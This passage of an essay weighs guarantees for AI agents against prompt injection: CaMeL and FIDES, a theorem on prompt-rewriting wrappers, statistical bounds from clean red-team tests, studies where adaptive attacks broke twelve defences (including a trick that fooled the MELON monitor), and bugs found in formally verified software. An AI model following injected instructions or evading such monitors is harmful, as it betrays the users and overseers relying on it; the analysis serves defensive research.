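CaMeL reduces task completion less when the models are stronger. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. In a separate security test, with 949 attack attempts for each model, CaMeL on each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. Every remaining success came from an instruction that crossed from one agent to another, and separating instructions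 from data prevented those too. None of these agents had any policies, so the protection came from fixed plans alone.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an attack success rate of zero in the same test without CaMeL, so adding CaMeL could only help against attacks outside the benchmark. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a selection of AgentDojo's original cases on a recent model, and none of the attacks worked. On newly generated cases, 17.5 percent of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5 percent against CaMeL. In the cases that got past CaMeL, either a premise failed or the attacker reached the goal without leaving the planned paths or breaking a policy. CaMeL completed 27.5 percent of the tasks in this test, while a filter called PromptArmor completed 90 percent and let through 7.5 percent of the attacks. A company that can easily undo the agent's mistakes might reasonably choose the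 filter.

### An impossibility theorem with its own premises

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that one class of defences can never be perfect. They study wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. Let $f(x)$ measure how badly the model behaves on prompt $x$, with prompts below a threshold $\tau$ counting as safe, and let $D(x)$ be the rewritten prompt. No wrapper can have all three of these properties:

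- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It preserves utility, meaning $D(x)=x$ for every safe prompt.
- It is complete, meaning $f(D(x))<\tau$ for every prompt.

Along a gradual path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the wrapper changes nothing until the edge of the safe region, where the score is exactly $\tau$. Because the wrapper is continuous and leaves every prompt just before the edge unchanged, it must leave the edge prompt unchanged too. The score there is still $\tau$, so the wrapper isn't complete. The argument also requires that the score change gradually and that the prompts form a single connected space.

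Bhatt and colleagues checked about 360 theorems in Lean, so the main doubt is whether the theorems' conditions describe real defences. Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, the risk score is $f(x)=x$, and the safety threshold is $\tau=0.5$. The wrapper $D(x)=\min(x,\,0.5)$ is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged. It fails to be complete only because it moves every unsafe prompt to exactly 0.5 rather than below it. If the model politely refuses at 0.5, this failure harms nobody, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge. They also prove a stronger result, that some prompts stay above the threshold, but it holds only when the score rises steeply enough compared with how the wrapper moves prompts.

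The theorem applies only to continuous wrappers. A discontinuous wrapper that leaves numbers below 0.5 alone and sends all others to 0 preserves utility and is complete. Many real filters are also discontinuous. A blocklist, for example, either matches a message or doesn't. Bhatt and colleagues exclude such filters from their result, and the exclusion matters in one of their own experiments. They scored 82 kinds of prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and found 66 unsafe. A simulated wrapper that could jump far enough to reach a safe prompt left none of them unsafe.

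Text isn't continuous either, because no sentence lies halfway between "pay Bob" and "pay Rob". Bhatt and colleagues reply that one can always draw a continuous function through a finite set of observed scores, and the theorem holds for that function. But the edge point the theorem identifies may lie between real prompts, where nobody could type it. Their version for finite sets, which needs no continuity, shows that a complete wrapper that preserves utility must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every attack with the same harmless message does this, and the main drawback is that someone has to log the original before the filter discards it.

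CaMeL and FIDES restrict what the agent does instead of rewriting what it reads, and they sacrifice some utility, so the trilemma for wrappers doesn't apply to them. It does count against a vendor's promise of a perfect filter that never alters a legitimate prompt, provided the filter actually responds smoothly to small changes.

### Whether the burden of evidence has shrunk

For attacks that try to add a new action to the agent's plan, the company now has less to verify. As with the payment gate, it can examine a conventional program instead of relying on the language model to resist injected instructions, and that program stays the same when the model changes.

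Much of the remaining burden now falls on labels and policies. To add a new server to Microsoft's experimental gateway, someone has to describe each tool's output, write a function that passes labels from the tool's inputs to its results, and write or choose a policy for it. These are short pieces of ordinary code that a reviewer can read and test separately. But, like the gate's specification, they are often specific to one company, and the log doesn't show whether a label is correct.

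People also have a reason to loosen policies that block legitimate work. Microsoft suggests starting in a mode that blocks nothing and turning on enforcement once false alarms are acceptably rare. That is sensible, but the people adjusting the rules will hear about every legitimate task FIDES would have blocked and may never hear about an attack that looser rules would allow.

The company can test its labels directly by asking outsiders to try to get a harmless marker sentence into any source it has labelled trusted, such as the meeting notes or a private repository. A single success shows that the source's label is wrong, whichever language model the agent uses.

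## What statistical guarantees assume

Suppose the company pays outsiders to attack its agent, and all 1,000 of their attempts fail. A statistician can use that record to calculate a statistical guarantee, which is a bound on how often attacks succeed. Like the theorem about the payment gate, the bound depends on assumptions, but an attacker can make some of them false just by writing a different email.

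### No successes in 1,000 attempts

Assume that every attempt succeeds with the same probability $p$ and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all $n$ of them fail is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n=1{,}000$, the limit is about 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would have no failures. For the 129 browser scenarios in which The Decoder reported no successful attack on Opus 5, the limit is about 2.3 percent.

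Now suppose the true rate is right at the 0.3 percent limit and an attacker also makes 1,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^{1000}=1-0.05=95\%.$$

However long the test is, a clean record can't rule out a 95 percent chance that an attacker who tries as often as the testers did will succeed at least once. To show that an attacker has at most a 1 percent chance of success over 1,000 attempts, the company would need about 300,000 clean trials, enough to support a limit of about one success per 100,000 attempts. The true rate may be much lower than that limit, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

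Real attack attempts are rarely independent, which sometimes helps the defender. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38 percent with ten and 99 percent with 100. The actual rates were lower probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, and repeated attempts on the hard ones keep failing.

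An attacker who learns can do far better than the formula predicts. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 always fools the agent and the rest never do. A test of 1,000 random phrasings has a 37 percent chance of finding none that work. But once an attacker finds one, every later attempt with it succeeds, perhaps against other companies' agents too. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that a public competition with 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced strategies that worked on 21 of the 41 behaviours tested and on several families of models.

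### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used several methods to attack the 12 defences mentioned earlier. Some of these defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers. The attacks work in a loop of proposing texts, scoring the responses and revising the most promising texts. In one version, a language model revises the texts, with up to 800 tries per scenario. In another, the researchers train the attacking model on its own results.

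| Approach | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
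| A check the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed in every case, and 95% |

In the original evaluations, attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded 2 percent of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark's fixed attacks, and Data Sentinel missed almost none of the attacks its developers tried. Nasr and colleagues found success rates as low as 1 percent when they ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

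MELON runs the agent a second time with a request only to summarise the data. If the agent takes the same actions again, the instruction must have come from the data, and MELON raises an alarm. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded against MELON. Zero successes in the 80 scenarios would give an upper limit of about 3.7 percent on the attack success rate, but the search attack succeeded in 89 percent of them, and half of those successes took 20 tries or fewer. When the attacking model had information about how MELON worked, it added a line telling any system that was only summarising to ignore the instruction, so the second run did not repeat the actions and MELON raised no alarm.

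The attacks succeeded less often against agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, in 47 to 81 percent of scenarios, depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger budget to raise those figures too.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Google DeepMind with newer models. In each of 100 scenarios, an agent works on a user's request while the attacker tries to make it take an unrelated, harmless action, such as recording a blood pressure reading while it books a tutoring session. Sixteen attacking agents share notes and try up to 320 texts per scenario.

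When the attackers ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a weaker model, Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. The formula would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3 percent. When the attackers ran on Argon itself, they succeeded in 13 percent of the scenarios within 150 tries and 34 percent within the full budget. The scenarios and the defending model were the same, so the extra failures came from the change of attacker. The tests ran without Google's protections outside the model, so a deployed product might do better.

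In the same experiment, attackers also failed less often when their attempts weren't independent. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, attackers who started with no list of strategies failed in 35 percent of scenarios, but in only 5 percent when they could save each successful strategy and reuse it in later scenarios.

Testing more of the same attacks doesn't solve this. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) made about 50,000 jailbreak attempts with fixed templates against each model it tested, and at most 0.2 percent worked. Nearly all its confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote the prompt after a refusal. A sample of 50,000 gives a very precise estimate of the success rate, but only for attackers who use those templates.

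*SecPO* (2026) reported that its training method cut attack success about tenfold and raised the average cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher cost might deter someone who sends spam to thousands of agents, but probably not someone trying to redirect a large invoice.

Defences that rely on a conventional program have done better so far. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker eventually got secrets past every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. A program that checked each reply before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, which checks an agent's actions against fixed rules. It reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8 to 4.2 percent,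 and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the researchers used a single attack template and a small model.

Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because these designs fix the plan in advance, so the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers sometimes need a margin of error instead of a failure rate. The proof about the braking car, for example, assumed that the camera network's distance estimate is never off by more than 1 metre. Conformal prediction can set such a margin from past errors.

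Suppose the engineers have 99 past errors, sorted from smallest to largest. If the next case is like the earlier ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. There is therefore a 95 percent chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest past error, and the engineers use that error as the margin. In general, the $k$-th smallest of $n$ past errors covers the next one with probability at least

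$$\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

The argument assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Cards drawn from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because drawing one ace makes another less likely. The argument doesn't require knowing how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

Distribution shift, a change in the kinds of cases that occur, breaks this premise. Suppose 10 percent of the test drives took place at night, and the margin covers 99 percent of errors by day but only 59 percent at night. Overall it covers

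$$0.9\times 99\%+0.1\times 59\%=95\%.$$

Coverage falls to 79 percent in winter, when half the driving is at night, even though the camera and the network haven't changed. Someone who wants the car to crash can wait for darkness, when coverage is 59 percent, or put up a misleading sign of a kind that wasn't in the test drives. The guarantee includes no coverage figure for such signs.

Statisticians can correct for some of this. If the engineers know that night driving will rise from 10 to 50 percent, they can give past night errors more weight, using a method that Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès published a rule that widens the margin after every miss and narrows it slightly after every success. Its long-run share of misses approaches the chosen level for any sequence of cases, including one an adversary picks. So a statistical guarantee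 doesn't have to assume anything about where cases come from. But the rule needs the right answer after each case, and it limits only the long-run average, so an attacker can still cause a miss in the case where it matters most.

Guarantees for language-model safeguards usually make the stronger assumption that samples are independent and come from a fixed source. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a limit on how many attacks a filtering model misses under this assumption. It warns that the limit may not hold if the mix of attacks, the users or the filtering model changes, and that it doesn't cover adaptive attackers.

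### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing combines a worst-case proof with an estimate. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, has a network label each copy, and uses the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if $p_A$ is above one half, the most common label stays the same for every image closer than

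$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Like a proof of local robustness, the guarantee covers every change within $R$, including changes chosen by an attacker.

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the system estimates it. Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies get the label "pedestrian". The formula for clean records then shows, at 95 percent confidence, that at most 0.3 percent of all possible noisy copies would get another label. So $p_A$ is at least 0.997, and with $\sigma=0.25$, $R$ is about 0.69. An attacker could therefore change one colour value in one pixel by 69 percent of the brightness range without changing the label. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, $R$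 allows each value to change by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps.

If each certificate has 95 percent confidence, an attacker who submits 1,000 images might expect up to 50 wrong certificates. The defender can reduce the chance of error from 5 percent to one in a billion by using only about seven times as many noisy copies of each image. The defender also generates the noise, so the samples are independent as long as the random-number generator works and the attacker can't predict it. The company that ran 1,000 test attacks had no such control, because the attacker chooses which attacks come next.

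Extending the idea to text has reintroduced an assumption about the attacker. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and combines the model's responses. Its original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters change. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), this rarely holds in practice, and the attack's success rate falls gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a curve fitted to two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but an attacker can write a prompt that still works with spelling mistakes, and its success rate can be far from the curve.

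### Failures too rare to test for

Even without an attacker, testing can't establish very low failure rates for some systems. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this requirement would run for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before failing. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years. To support the requirement at 95 percent confidence, they would have to test for about three times as long without seeing a failure.

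Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer with no earlier opinion about a program, they calculated the chance that it runs for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure as

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion. Strong earlier evidence would shorten the test, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that experience with other software could supply enough of it.

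These figures depend on how quickly testers can try inputs. The flight computer processes ten inputs a second, so testers can't run inputs much faster than real use does. But Butler and Finelli calculated that for a system with one input a day, tests lasting a tenth of a second each would cut the expected wait to 1.3 years. The payment gate is more like that system. If each test took a tenth of a second, the company could run three billion random requests on 10,000 machines in about eight hours, and a run with no failures would put an upper bound of one per billion requests on the failure rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, but wrote that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test set-up can be trusted to recognise a failure.

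This low failure rate is much less useful against an attacker. Suppose a bug makes the gate pay one unsigned account out of ten billion ten-digit numbers. Three billion random requests have a 74 percent chance of missing it. The gate comfortably meets the limit, since it fails on only one random request in ten billion. But an attacker who finds the bug in the code and controls that account can steal money with a single request. An attempt to prove the gate correct would have failed at that account number.

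### Which premises an attacker can break

| Guarantee | Premise | What can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Bound from a clean test | Later attacks come from the same source as the tested ones | An attacker who sends something else |
| Bound from a clean test | Attempts are independent | An attacker who learns from failures |
| Conformal margin | Past and new cases are exchangeable | An attacker's choice of case, or a change in conditions such as a new season |
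| Randomized smoothing | The change is smaller than $R$ | An attacker who makes a larger change |
| Randomized smoothing | The noise is random | A faulty or predictable generator |
| Payment gate | The specification is right and the proof checker is sound | Human error |
| Payment gate | The logic is consistent | Nothing, since it is either consistent already or not |
| Payment gate | Every payment passes through the gate | Human error, such as a new tool that can also pay |
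| Payment gate | The compiler and hardware are faithful | Faults, or an attacker with access to the server or the build system |
| Payment gate | Nobody can forge signatures | A stolen key or a new algorithm |

An attacker can break the first premise in the table with only the agent's email address, but defeating the gate requires finding an existing mistake, discovering new mathematics, or getting access that the company can try to deny. Defeating the gate can still be easy, for example if the company card number is in the mailbox.

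A guarantee based on testing also assumes that the system and its attackers will behave after the test as they did during it. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until the system has passed before attacking. Continued monitoring can limit the damage, as long as someone can withdraw the system's approval.

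Whether a guarantee assumes anything about an attacker's choices matters more than whether it is a proof or a statistical result, which is not a difference in kind. Randomized smoothing relies on sampling, but its guarantee holds against any attacker who stays within its radius. A verifier's proof of local robustness also covers only changes up to a certain size, and an attacker is free to make a larger one. When nobody is attacking and conditions are stable, a proof and a long test differ mainly in how low a failure rate each can support and the resources each requires.

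Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 paper helps explain why the difference grows with repeated attempts. They argue that proofs and good engineering practice are evidence that a program is perfect, meaning free of faults, and not evidence for any particular failure rate above zero. Suppose the company gives a 1 percent chance that one of the gate's premises is false. If the premises are true, no request can succeed, so the chance of a loss is at most 1 percent, whether there is one request or a million. With a tested agent, if each independent attempt has a true 0.3 percent chance of succeeding, the chance of a loss is 0.9 percent after three attempts, 1.2 percent after four and 95 percent after a thousand.

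The company's confidence in the premises is still a matter of degree, and the 1 percent is hard to justify. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. They had also pointed out in a 1993 paper that finding an error in a proof does not show how often the program fails, which might be almost never or almost always.

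## Does resting on fewer premises lower the risk?

Supporters of formal verification expect a proof to limit doubt to a few premises that people can examine. If they are right, faults in verified software should occur where the proof relied on a premise, and rarely in the parts that were proved.

### Hunting for faults in verified software

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers with randomly generated C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. A difference meant at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong machine code for some valid program.

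One of the 11 was CompCert, which comes with a proof for most of its stages. Six of its wrong-code bugs were in unverified front-end code. One made the compiled program treat −1 as larger than 1. Two more bugs arose because the formal description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced oversized instructions that the next tool in the chain rejected. The team also found a few crashes.

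Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimise the code, in about six years of processor time. They found bugs in those stages in all the other compilers they tested. They had designed their program generator mainly to expose errors in those stages, so the verified code got the hardest test. However, the generator didn't produce programs with floating-point numbers or strings.

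Distributed systems, which keep copies of the same data in agreement on several machines, are notoriously hard to program. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified research prototypes called IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code, duplicated and dropped network packets, and simulated disk errors. They found 16 bugs:

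- Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Nine of these could make a server crash or hang.
- Two were in specifications. IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request only once. The researchers disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers disputed that this was a bug.
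- Three were in verification tools. One tool misread the output when the prover crashed and reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false.

In more than eight months, the team found no errors in the protocols, the rules the machines follow to reach agreement. Four widely used unverified systems had 12 reported protocol bugs in a single year. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total bug counts because the unverified systems have far more features and users.

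They also built a toolkit that tests only the specifications, the tools and the shim layer, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. This supports the claim that a proof leaves less to test, but the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests because they designed the toolkit after finding the bugs.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes Kiran Gopinathan's test of lean-zip in April 2026. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation, so that the AI agent running the test wouldn't know that anyone had verified the code and give up early. The agent ran 16 fuzzers, programs that try random inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs they found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

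They did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had verified. This code uses whatever file size the header gives without checking it, and can crash by trying to allocate too much memory. The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n+24$ bytes, but for $n=2^{64}-1$ the sum wraps round to 23. The program then reads the file into a space that is far too small. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this bug.

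The clean result is weaker evidence for the value of proofs than it seems. The main theorem states that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, whereas the fuzzers mostly looked for crashes and memory errors. Lean prevents many memory errors even in code without proofs.

### The dispute over libcrux

In November 2025 a user found that libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, produced wrong results on some platforms. In *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography*, published on 5 February 2026, the rival firm Symbolic Software reported further faults and accused people who verify software of promising too much. One fault was a message counter in a related library, hpke-rs, that returns to zero after about four billion messages. The encryption then reuses values that it must use only once, which lets an attacker read or forge messages.

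Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, replied for Cryspen a week later. He wrote that the reported bugs were in unverified code and that nobody had found any in the verified code. He also described nine years of use of an older library, HACL*, which has 135,000 lines generated from verified code and 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code. Users found most of its bugs in those 1,800 lines. The developers twice found a mistake in a specification and had to change both the code and the proofs.

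The critics replied the same day with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which reports two wrong specifications and a false lemma. All three concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key. One step of the standard turns a small number $x$ of $d$ bits into

$$\left\lfloor\frac{3329\,x+2^{d-1}}{2^d}\right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The specification had 1,664 in place of $2^{d-1}$, probably because its author copied the constant from the formula above it. For $x=0$ and $d=1$, the standard gives 0 and the specification gives 832. The false lemma stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit into a single bit.

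The program computed the right values, so no valid proof could have shown that it matched the wrong specifications. A sound checker would also have rejected the lemma. But Cryspen's build settings made the checker accept these parts without checking them, while a status document listed them as verified.

Bhargavan was right that nobody had shown verified code misbehaving, but the critics were right that users who read "verified" had been relying on proofs that nobody ran. The critics' fuller paper, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), counts thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differed in how well they documented what the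 proofs covered and whether they ran the proofs routinely. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) put the total at sixteen across six Cryspen projects.

| Software | Faults in unverified code, libraries or runtime | Faults in specifications, models, proofs or tools | Verified code that broke a proved property |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (wrong-code bugs) | 6 | 2 | None found |
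| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 5 | None found |
| lean-zip | 2 | None found | None found |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 9 | 4 | None reported |

The last column fits the first view, on which verified systems should almost never violate a proved property. The other columns fit the third view, since the faults lay outside what the proofs covered. But users of these systems still faced crashes, lost data and unreadable messages, as we would expect on the second view. The table also can't show how often such faults cause harm, because it counts faults rather than the failures they cause.

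### Adding up the doubt

Suppose the company doubts each of the payment gate's six premises at 1 percent, meaning that it gives each a 1 percent chance of being false. If $p_i$ is the doubt about premise $i$, then

$$P(\text{at least one premise is false})\;\le\;p_1+p_2+\dots+p_6=6\%.$$

The sum counts every case in which a premise is false, and counts a case more than once if several premises are false in it. So 6 percent is an upper limit on the chance that at least one premise is false, whether or not the premises are independent. That chance is $1-0.99^6$, or about 5.9 percent, if they are independent, and 1 percent if they are always all true or all false.

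This limit applies throughout the gate's lifetime if the premises and the company's doubts about them stay the same. A false premise doesn't always cost money, because a gate that passed a faulty checker may still be correct.

Resting on fewer premises lowers the risk only if the total doubt about them also falls. If an engineer splits "the compiler and hardware are faithful" into a dozen smaller premises, the list gets longer but the total doubt stays the same. If sixty premises each have a 0.01 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 0.6 percent, while a single vague premise such as "the server is secure" might have a 20 percent chance of being false.

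In practice the premises are unlikely to be equally doubtful. Suppose the company assigns a 5 percent chance of being false to the premise that every payment passes through the gate, 2 percent to the specification, 0.5 percent to the compiler and hardware, and 0.1 percent to each of the other three. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 7.8 percent. A perfect proof checker would lower that bound by only 0.1 percentage points, while a day spent looking for ways to make payments that bypass the gate might lower it by several.

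The sum also covers only the premises someone has listed. The gate's six premises include that the proof checker is sound, but not that anyone ran it on the current version of the gate. After libcrux, the company should add that premise, which it can check in minutes. It should also add some doubt for premises nobody has thought of, though it can't calculate how much.

### A fallible agent behind a possibly perfect gate

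The agent also protects the company, because it resists most injected instructions by itself. An unapproved payment goes through the gate only if the agent requests it and the gate releases it. With two ordinary programs, multiplying the two failure rates can give a badly wrong estimate of how often both fail.

Suppose two programs each fail on one request in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. But suppose that 1 percent of requests are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the others. Each still fails on one request in 1,000, but both fail on

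$$0.01\times0.1\times0.1=\frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

which is 100 times as often. Experiments with separately written programs have found shared failures of this kind. Yang and colleagues, on the other hand, never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around the problem when one of the two programs is very simple. The idea came from work on the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody claimed it was free of faults. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

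Let $a$ be the chance that the complex system fails on a random request, and let $b$ be the probability that the simple system is not perfect, meaning that there is some request on which it would fail. A perfect system never fails, so both can fail only if the simple system is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. This gives

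$$P(\text{both fail})\;\le\;P(\text{complex system fails and simple system is imperfect})=a\times b.$$

The last step requires the complex system's failure on this request to be independent of the simple system's imperfection. Littlewood and Rushby argue that this holds once the values of $a$ and $b$ are known. Imperfection is a property of the whole simple system and doesn't depend on which request arrives, so hard requests no longer make the two dependent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues emphasise in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that the product is valid only in special cases, where the simple system could plausibly be perfect.

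For the company, $a$ might be 0.3 percent, the limit that 1,000 failed test attacks support. The gate can be imperfect only if a premise is false, so $b$ is at most 6 percent. The chance that a random attack succeeds is then at most

$$0.003\times0.06=0.00018,$$

or about one in 5,600.

A persistent attacker can undo most of the benefit of the agent's resistance. After 1,000 independent attempts, the agent has a 95 percent chance of having given in at least once, and the limit on the company's risk rises to 5.7 percent, almost all of its 6 percent doubt about the gate. An attacker who has found a flaw in the gate will also work harder on the agent, so the gate's imperfection and the agent's failure are no longer independent, though the 6 percent limit still holds.

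Even without an attacker, nobody knows $a$ and $b$ exactly, and estimates of them may be linked. If the complex system fails in testing, engineers may wonder whether they misunderstood what both systems were supposed to do. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term $C$ for causes common to both, which makes the limit roughly $C+a\times b$. With $C=10^{-5}$, $a=10^{-3}$ and $b=10^{-2}$, the limit is $2\times10^{-5}$. Making the simple system ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower this only to $1.1\times10^{-5}$, because $C$ would not change.

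A 2005 flight from Hong Kong to London gives an example of a common cause. Two of the Airbus A340's engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The plane had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, and the one that the system rated healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but this backup depended on the computers it was meant to monitor, because the warning computer discarded its signal unless both of them had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

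Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, derived an upper limit on the chance of failure that needs no assumption about how opinions on $a$ and $b$ are linked. Suppose an engineer is 95 percent confident that $a$ is below $10^{-5}$ and 95 percent confident that $b$ is below $10^{-2}$. The product of the two claims is one in ten million, but the limit is about 5 percent because the engineer could be wrong about both at once. Doubt about the claims can therefore matter far more than the claimed values. If the engineer is also certain that $a$ is below $10^{-3}$ and $b$ is below $10^{-1}$, the limit falls to about one in 100,000.

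### One fault under many proofs

These calculations concern a single system. If many systems rest on the same premise, one fault can affect all of them, a danger DeMillo and Lipton call a single point of collapse. Once a proof checker accepts a result, people build later proofs on it without examining it again. As AI systems add millions of results that nobody reads, a false one becomes more likely to enter a shared library. Since anything follows from a false statement, even a tiny fault could then have an arbitrarily large effect.

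The argument is right that an attacker needs only one such fault. But a false lemma in a library doesn't make the other theorems false, and proofs that don't use it remain valid. However many results are added, a false lemma can enter the library only if the checker has a bug or somebody adds a false axiom. Mistaken definitions are more likely, but they usually produce true theorems about the wrong thing, and nobody can derive a contradiction from those.

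The usual reply is that shared parts get the most scrutiny, and that one repair fixes the problem for everybody. Fonseca and colleagues provide some support for this. Each of the three systems they studied had its own custom-built shim layer, so a repair to one did nothing for the others. They recommend shim layers that many projects can reuse. According to Bhargavan, HACL* also benefited from sharing, because Firefox and Linux developers reviewed and tested the code they took from it.

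However, widely used code hasn't necessarily been examined closely. Every Lean 4 program that stores an array of bytes uses the faulty part of the runtime, yet the fault went undetected until Gopinathan's agent attacked that code. Ordinary use would never have exposed it, because ordinary files don't have a stated length of $2^{64}-1$ bytes. The Lean kernel bugs of 2026 were also found mainly through deliberate searches.

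A repair also helps only the people who hear about it and install it. According to Symbolic Software, Cryspen fixed the November fault quietly, and users got a security advisory only because outsiders filed one. On 12 February, Cryspen (2026) published an advisory for several later fixes and credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the faults. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a commentary that strongly favours Kobeissi, quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

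### When sharing a premise helps

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a payment gate, and a faulty proof checker would always approve an unsafe gate. The companies could all use one checker, or each could write its own.

| Arrangement | Doubt about each checker | Average number of unsafe gates | Chance of at least one | Chance of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
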